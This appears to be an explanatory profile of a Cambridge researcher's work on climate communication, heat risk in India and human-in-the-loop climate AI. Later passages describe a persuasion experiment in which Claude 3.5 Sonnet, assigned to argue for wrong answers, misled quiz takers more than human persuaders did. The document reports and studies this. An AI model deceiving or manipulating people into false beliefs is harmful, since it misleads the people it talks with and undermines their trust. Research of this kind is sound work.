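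The researchers expected the companies, with their billions of dollars, to be best at redirecting the conversation, but the results showed the opposite. When NGOs raised a topic, 57% of the intergovernmental bodies' responses and 20% of the companies' were statistically significant. When intergovernmental bodies raised one, the figures were 53% for NGOs and 33% for the companies. When the companies raised one, only 30% and 13% of the other two groups' responses were significant. All these rates exceed the 5% expected by chance. The companies had the most effect when they talked more about corporate sustainability or their support for science education, which NGOs then talked about more too.

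Weather disasters had little effect on what any of the three groups tweeted about, so the oil companies were not unusual in this, and stock returns made no clear difference either. The data show the companies promoting their own sustainability work. The University of Cambridge nonetheless announced in *Emissions and evasions* that oil companies "subtly reset online conversations", ignoring extreme weather in favour of praise for that work. The paper's introduction makes a similar claim about reframing.

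Even the significant responses show only who tends to tweet after whom. An NGO that posts about corporate sustainability after Shell does may be attacking Shell's claims, which would be little evidence that Shell has reframed the debate. A court ruling or a pipeline decision could prompt all three groups to post, some a day later than others, and the model controls only for disasters and stock prices. The researchers chose accounts with at least 10,000 followers on the assumption that they were influential, but their list includes the coal company Peabody, which had 8,700.

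Tweets are better suited to studying what companies themselves say. Another team examined more than 120,000 tweets from the oil and gas, plastics and agrichemical industries and found that the three were strongly connected and all used social media to deny climate change and delay action, according to Mongabay's *Fossil fuel, plastic and agrichemical companies coordinate social media on climate change* (2025). This supports Debnath's concern about corporate messages, but not the idea that companies steer their critics.

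Debnath's group has continued to study climate communication. A Keynes Fund project for 2024–26 uses large language models to compare economic, religious and environmental arguments for climate spending in India. The Collective Intelligence and Design Group has also announced a computational social science paper in *Science Advances* and a paper in *PNAS Nexus* on catalysing collective climate action.

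### Heat across India

Debnath's work on heat continues the housing research more directly. He and Bardhan had studied hot flats in Mumbai. In 2023, they worked with Michelle Bell, an environmental health researcher at Yale, to study the 2022 heatwave across India and whether the Indian government's measure of climate vulnerability took such heat into account.

The official measure is the Climate Vulnerability Index, developed by India's Department of Science and Technology. It combines indicators of people's livelihoods, the natural environment, institutions and infrastructure, but does not measure physical heat. The researchers compared it with the heat index, which is widely used in the United States and combines air temperature and humidity to estimate how hot it feels. Sweat evaporates more slowly in humid air, so the same temperature puts more strain on the body.

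In *Lethal heatwaves are challenging India's sustainable development* (2023), Debnath, Bardhan and Bell found that more than 90% of India was in the "extreme caution" or "danger" range of the heat index. The government estimated that 20% of the country was vulnerable to climate change, according to Down To Earth's *India underestimating heatwave impact*. Debnath told the magazine that the official index was "a robust metric" but underestimated the danger from heatwaves.

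Delhi's government had identified the south and north-east of the city as most vulnerable, but the heat index put the entire city in the danger category, The Wire reported. Bardhan warned that people in affordable housing would suffer most from overheating indoors because they have less money for cooling.

The 90% and the 20% measure different things, so the gap between them does not show how wrong the government was. The heat index describes the weather people face, while the official index describes how badly a region would cope with climate change in general. A rich district and a poor one can have the same heat index on the same day, with very different consequences. The 90% also depends on where the categories begin. On the US National Weather Service's scale, "extreme caution" starts at a felt temperature of about 32°C, which much of India exceeds on ordinary summer days. The comparison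 does establish that the official index leaves out a serious hazard, which was the paper's main point.

A better map would combine both kinds of information. CEEW, a research institute in New Delhi, has since mapped heat risk in 734 Indian districts using 35 indicators of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Its map includes humidity and night-time heat as well as daytime temperature. The choice of heat measure is open to debate. Dey, a researcher on another Indian study of heat stress, told Dialogue Earth for *In South Asia, heat stress kills without a heatwave* that heat indices should also account for wind and direct radiation. The heat index leaves out both, which matters for people who work in the sun.

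Debnath, Bardhan and Bell then argued that heatwaves could slow or reverse India's progress towards the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, 17 targets on matters such as hunger, health and gender equality. They compared India's record on the goals from 2001 to 2021 with deaths from extreme weather over the same period. India's global ranking fell, and it missed 11 of the goals, according to the University of Cambridge's *Killer heatwaves endanger India's development*. Heat may well have held back progress on health or farming, but this comparison cannot show by how much, because many other things changed in India over those 20 years and a ranking also depends on how other countries do.

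A heat index also does not measure deaths. *India has suffered over 24,000 heatwave-related deaths since 1992*, an article by the same researchers, also in Down To Earth, gives a national toll, but a toll has to come from death records. To estimate deaths from a heat map, researchers need to know how mortality changes with temperature in each place, and Indian records are often not good enough to show this. *Heatwave-Related Mortality Across Indian Cities Under Future Climate Scenarios* (2026) had to use national mortality figures because consistent long-term records for individual cities were not available.

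In his recent heat projects, Debnath looks more closely at who suffers. In 2023 Bardhan, Debnath and Mukherjee published a comment in *Nature*, "Factor in gender to beat the heat in impoverished settlements", which follows from the focus groups with women in resettled slums. The Asian Development Bank funded a 2024–25 project on women's resilience to heat stress. UK Research and Innovation, the government's research funding body, is funding RAHAT 2.0, a 2025–26 project on gender-sensitive solutions to heatwaves in India. A third project, funded by the Minderoo Foundation for 2025–27, uses data science to study heatwave deaths in India and how they differ by gender. It should supply some of the mortality evidence that the 2023 study lacked.

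## The argument for AI guided by human knowledge

While studying heat deaths, Debnath saw that records are often missing for the people most at risk, and his argument about AI starts from this problem. Debnath, Creutzig and colleagues (2023) argued in *Harnessing human and machine intelligence for planetary-level climate action* that AI trained on such records can harm the people they leave out, and that designers should therefore build human knowledge into it. The paper, published in *npj Climate Action* in August 2023, is a perspective article, so it argues for a position and contains no experiment.

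Sovacool and Shuckburgh were the other two authors. Felix Creutzig works in Berlin, at the Technical University and the Mercator Research Institute on Global Commons and Climate Change. In *Digitalization and the Anthropocene* (2022), Creutzig, Acemoglu and colleagues linked digital technology to inequality, political power and the state of the planet. One of their co-authors was Jürgen Renn, the historian of science whose idea of an "epistemic web" is central to the 2023 paper.

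### From missing data to harm

Indigenous communities in poor countries leave a much smaller digital record of their views on climate change than scientists, teachers and businesses in rich ones. In the University of Cambridge's announcement of the paper, Debnath warned that AI would "only see climate change and climate solutions through their eyes". Physical measurements are uneven too. The towers that measure the exchange of carbon dioxide between land and air stand mostly in Europe and North America, according to *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information and its Impact* (Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues, 2026). Debnath called the overall gap "hard to quantify accurately" in SciDev.Net's *Data bias fuelling flawed AI climate predictions* (2023).

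AI systems can inherit these gaps. Most of the leading AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with the output of a conventional forecasting model. ERA5 covers the whole globe, but it relies more on the conventional model where there are few instruments, and AI systems learn that model's errors as if they were real weather. For example, Mozaffari and colleagues report that ERA5 uses fixed maps of land use in the Amazon, so it misses the effects of deforestation and underestimates climate trends recorded by ground stations.

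These errors can then affect people through the decisions they influence. Debnath and his co-authors imagine officials using AI to plan emission cuts for a city in the Global South without considering migration or urban sprawl. In another example, an AI system with no indigenous knowledge excludes local communities from conservation decisions.

The paper also warns that biased AI could weaken political institutions and lead to "societal tipping events", sudden large changes in how a society thinks or behaves. This is the weakest step in the argument, because the paper doesn't estimate how much a biased climate model would add to the many other causes of political instability. Mozaffari and colleagues later cited the paper for a similar warning, but their citation adds no evidence because the paper's argument is conceptual.

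The proposed remedy also works better for some gaps than others. Residents can tell a planner which streets flood or why they keep their windows shut in hot weather, but they cannot supply 30 years of missing rainfall measurements. Collecting such records requires instruments and people to maintain them. Mozaffari and colleagues call for investment in both observation networks and work with local communities.

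### The three main ideas

In human-in-the-loop AI, people continually supply knowledge and correct the system's errors. When the system cannot solve a problem, a person steps in, and the correction goes back into the system. For urban planning, Debnath and colleagues suggest drawing on people's experience of living in a city. For carbon capture and climate engineering, they suggest training AI on public attitudes and using it to compare hundreds of ways to cut emissions. The tweets in Debnath's geoengineering study were mostly American, which shows how hard it would be to collect those attitudes fairly.

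Data justice means fairness in how people are visible, represented and treated through the digital data they produce. The authors divide it into five parts:

- The benefits of AI should reduce economic and social vulnerability.
- People should have a say in how AI systems work, and be able to refuse or withdraw consent for the use of their data.
- Communities should be able to own data, for example through cooperatives, so that a few companies do not control it all.
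- Groups that face discrimination should help to design and govern data systems.
- Every region should have access to digital infrastructure. The authors want governments to treat broadband as a public good.

They adapted this scheme from Max Lacey-Barnacle and Adrian Smith's comparison of data justice with energy justice, so it has much in common with Debnath's doctoral work on energy justice.

The epistemic web is Renn's vision of a future internet organised around knowledge. Today a web page usually links to another in one direction, with no indication of how the two are related. Renn's links would run both ways and carry labels, so that documents described one another. The idea is based on a theory of knowledge as three connected networks: the people who produce and exchange it, the texts and technologies that carry it, and the concepts it contains.

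Debnath and his co-authors use the term more loosely, for a shared body of diverse knowledge about climate change, biodiversity, pollution, land use and food. AI would learn from this knowledge and help extend it, in a loop they call "data from knowledge" and "knowledge from data". But better links between documents would not add knowledge that nobody has written down. Someone would still have to collect it, as Debnath did with his focus groups in resettled slums.

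### Five accountability risks

The authors took a list of five risks from a 2020 review by Maranke Wieringa of research on accountability for algorithms. Accountability here means that whoever builds or uses a system must explain it to a forum, such as a regulator or a court, that can impose consequences. An imaginary city that uses AI to decide which districts receive heat warnings could run into all five:

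- Actor-related risk comes from the people who build the system. The developers employ no climate or social scientists, so nobody thinks to include the temperature inside top-floor flats.
- Forum-related risk arises when outsiders cannot examine the system. The city council cannot see how the model ranks districts, and the supplier can publish only the results that flatter it.
- Relationship-related risk comes from distance between the developers and the people affected. Residents of informal settlements are missing from the data and have no way to add what they know.
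- Account-related risk is confusion over who must explain what. After a warning fails, the supplier blames the weather data and the weather service blames the model.
- Consequence-related risk comes from a lack of rules and penalties. The supplier keeps its contract and sells the same system to other cities.

The paper illustrates account-related risk with a system that predicts the effects of extreme weather with 98% accuracy in the Global North and 60% in the Global South. These figures are invented, not measured. They appear under the heading "Example scenario", with no dataset, forecasting system or definition of accuracy to support them. The example also fits the category poorly, because unequal accuracy is a different problem from confusion over who is responsible.

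### "Align", and the example of ChatGPT

In AI safety research, alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what people intend, or to act on acceptable values. Debnath and his co-authors use "co-aligning" AI with the epistemic web to mean fitting AI's data, design and purpose to diverse human knowledge and to the needs of climate policy. A system aligned in this way would add to shared knowledge, support practical measures to cut emissions or adapt to climate change, and reduce injustice in training data. The paper is therefore mainly about whom AI represents and what it is for, with little on how to control a system that pursues the wrong goal.

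Debnath and his co-authors used ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released less than a year earlier, as their main example of a human-in-the-loop system. OpenAI trained it partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers adjust the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Debnath and his co-authors noted that ChatGPT could answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes and challenge false premises, but warned that it already produced "hallucinatory results", or confident falsehoods.

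The example combines two processes. Human raters shape a model during training, but a user who corrects it in conversation does not automatically change what it will tell the next person. Choosing one answer over another also does not supply facts about a village that was never in the data. The paper also cites an experiment by Schramowski and colleagues, who used people's answers to 117 questions to steer a language model away from toxic text. This shows that human judgement can change a model's behaviour, but not that it can improve climate policy.

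### Who is in the loop?

The people in the loop have biases of their own, and some have more power than others. A developer chooses whom to consult and can ignore the answers. The Kenyans hired to make ChatGPT less toxic, for example, were in the loop but had little power over the product. In *Why Does a Responsible Climate Action AI Need the Arts and Humanities?*, Debnath (2025) criticised the use of cheap data workers from the Global South, citing a *Time* investigation into these Kenyans, who earned less than $2 an hour.

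The paper calls for engineers, social scientists, philosophers, officials and the public to help guide AI, and its data justice measures would give communities some control over data. This is better than just adding a human reviewer, but the paper does not explain what should happen when the participants disagree. It notes that one researcher had counted 21 definitions of fairness, which a system cannot necessarily satisfy all at once. For a heat-warning system, participants may have to choose between equal accuracy in every district and saving the most lives overall.

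Two African researchers commented on the paper to SciDev.Net. Obed Ogega of the African Academy of Sciences agreed with the proposal and thought it was needed more in developing countries, where data gaps are larger. Joab Odhiambo of Meru University of Science and Technology in Kenya stressed that accurate weather monitoring, and action based on it, also depend on infrastructure, education, funding and governance. Some press coverage made the paper sound like an empirical study. The Next Web's *AI could fall short on climate change due to biased datasets* (2023) reported that the researchers had "found" that bias could limit AI's usefulness, and said the paper was published in *Nature*, a different journal from the same publisher.

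### Later tests of AI weather forecasts

A conceptual paper can show that a problem is plausible and suggest a remedy, but it cannot measure the problem or show that the remedy works. Later research on weather forecasts has tested the first part of the argument, with mixed results.

Two studies reviewed by Mozaffari and colleagues support Debnath's concern. Linsenmeier and Shrader found that a seven-day temperature forecast in a rich country was more accurate than a one-day forecast in a poor country. Olivetti and Messori compared a European AI model with its conventional counterpart and found larger improvements in wealthier and more densely populated regions.

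In *SAFE*, Masi and Balestriero (2025) checked six AI models' forecasts for 2020 and grouped the results by national income. By 48 hours ahead, the models' skill fell as income rose for both variables tested, the temperature about 1.5 kilometres up and the pressure pattern higher in the atmosphere. This is the opposite of the 98% and 60% scenario. Part of the reason may be that many poorer countries are in the tropics, where these two quantities vary less from day to day and are easier to predict. The researchers also used ERA5 as the correct answer, so a model could score well in a region with few instruments by reproducing ERA5's mistakes.

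Tests against direct observations avoid that problem. *MAUSAM* (2025) compared seven AI models with weather stations, rain gauges and satellite images during the South Asian monsoon. The models forecast temperature, wind, rain and cloud impressively well, but had limitations in regions with little data. AI can therefore forecast well in a poorer part of the world, at least for some purposes, and the size of any disadvantage depends on the place, the variable and the measure of accuracy.

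None of these studies tests human-in-the-loop design. A direct test would compare the predictions of two versions of the same system, one built with local people's knowledge and one without, and the decisions that followed. The decisions matter because, as Mozaffari and colleagues point out, even a precise forecast does little for people without solid shelter.

### The AI persuasion experiment

Since 2023 Debnath's group has moved from this general argument to several projects on how people use AI. A Cambridge Humanities Research Grant funded the first, a small study of responsible climate AI in 2023–24. The Collective Intelligence and Design Group also lists an AI Persuasion Project for 2024–25, which probably led to a large experiment that Debnath helped to run as one of five equal lead authors in a team of 40.

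Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, recruited 1,242 people in the United States. Some took a quiz of ten two-choice questions, either alone or while chatting online with a persuader. The persuader was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, and was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer to each question. The questions covered general knowledge, invented names that sounded real, and events two weeks in the future. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders won £10 bonuses.

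| Result | Language model | Human persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz takers chose the answer the persuader wanted | 67.5% | 59.9% |
| The same, when the persuader argued for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The same, when the persuader argued for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Correct answers after truthful persuasion | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| Correct answers after deceptive persuasion | 55.1% | 62.4% |

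People who worked alone got 70.2% right, so the model raised accuracy more than human persuaders did when arguing for the right answer and lowered it more when arguing for a wrong one. (In the middle rows, an answer about the future counted as right if it matched the recent trend.) The model's advantage in deception is the firmer result, because its lead in truthful persuasion was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed 12 very easy questions.

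The model also wrote more than five times as much text as the humans. In the cleaned chat records, it sent 9,027 messages averaging 29 words, while they sent 3,538 averaging 13. Each question had a three-minute limit, so some of the model's advantage may have come from fast typing. The human persuaders were ordinary online participants, and a chance to win £10 is a small incentive compared with those in sales or politics. The experiment covered one model, now superseded, and did not measure whether the effects lasted. The model's lead also shrank by about one percentage point with each question.

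In the experiment, about 91% of the people paired with the model recognised that it was AI, yet it still persuaded many of them to give wrong answers. This complicates the 2023 paper's use of ChatGPT, in which conversation was a way for people to notice and correct the machine's errors. People overseeing AI may need independent information, and time to check it, to be much of a safeguard.

### AI in local government, data centres and teaching

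Debnath is also part of a project on how local authorities in England use AI for decisions about land, transport and water. Kwadwo Oti-Sarpong of Cambridge's Department of Engineering leads it, with funding from ai@cam, the university's AI programme. The team is studying why councils consider AI and what part ethics plays in the decision, and plans to produce guidance and training, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ethically-rooted AI for public value*. Debnath and the economist Diane Coyle co-lead a parallel project on similar questions at national level.

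In an interview for ai@cam's *Decision-making with AI* (2025), Debnath explained human-in-the-loop design using ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which collect ratings that help to improve the model. For a city, he said, the feedback could come from experts, non-governmental organisations and people who do the day-to-day work. The team began with workshops for city planners and council decision-makers. That is a sensible place to start because these officials will decide whether to use AI, but residents have no clear role in the project as described. Without one, the project would leave out the people whose missing knowledge prompted the 2023 proposal.

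Debnath hopes the project will show that keeping people involved is the way to make AI "safer and more responsible". To test that, the researchers would also need to look for cases in which human involvement slows a decision, adds bias or makes no difference.

The group has also returned to AI's environmental impact. The 2023 paper called AI a "double-edged sword" because it can cut emissions in one place and add to them in another. In March 2026 the University of Cambridge (2026) announced an international review of AI data centres and their demands on energy and the environment. The reviewers identified institutional constraints, gaps in technology and resistance to changing behaviour as the main barriers, and proposed nine areas for research. They wrote the review because nobody had a comprehensive framework for judging what low-carbon technology could contribute across the AI industry,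 according to the Payne Institute's *Reviewing the socio-technical dynamics of AI, data centers and digitalization on energy* (2026).

Besides his AI for Sustainability course at CHIA, Debnath teaches the fundamentals of machine learning to public policy students, according to the University of Cambridge.

### His statements on safety and regulation

Debnath uses "responsible and safe AI" to mean AI that is fair, accountable, transparent, ethical and sustainable. In his 2025 essay, he argued that biased programming and algorithms usually have technical fixes, but that biased data are harder to correct because they come from real inequalities, such as poor internet access. His example of a fix was a watermark that identifies text written by AI. Watermarks can make AI more transparent, but they do not remove its bias. Debnath wants philosophers to help decide which values a system should prioritize,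 and social scientists to study the communities it will affect.

In his most direct statement on regulation, Debnath wrote with Schoenegger and other colleagues that regulators should consider how to monitor and limit the use of AI for mass persuasion, especially where misinformation could do serious harm. They also called for public education about how language models persuade, and for stronger safeguards against deception, since Claude had misled people without anyone making a special effort to get around its restrictions.
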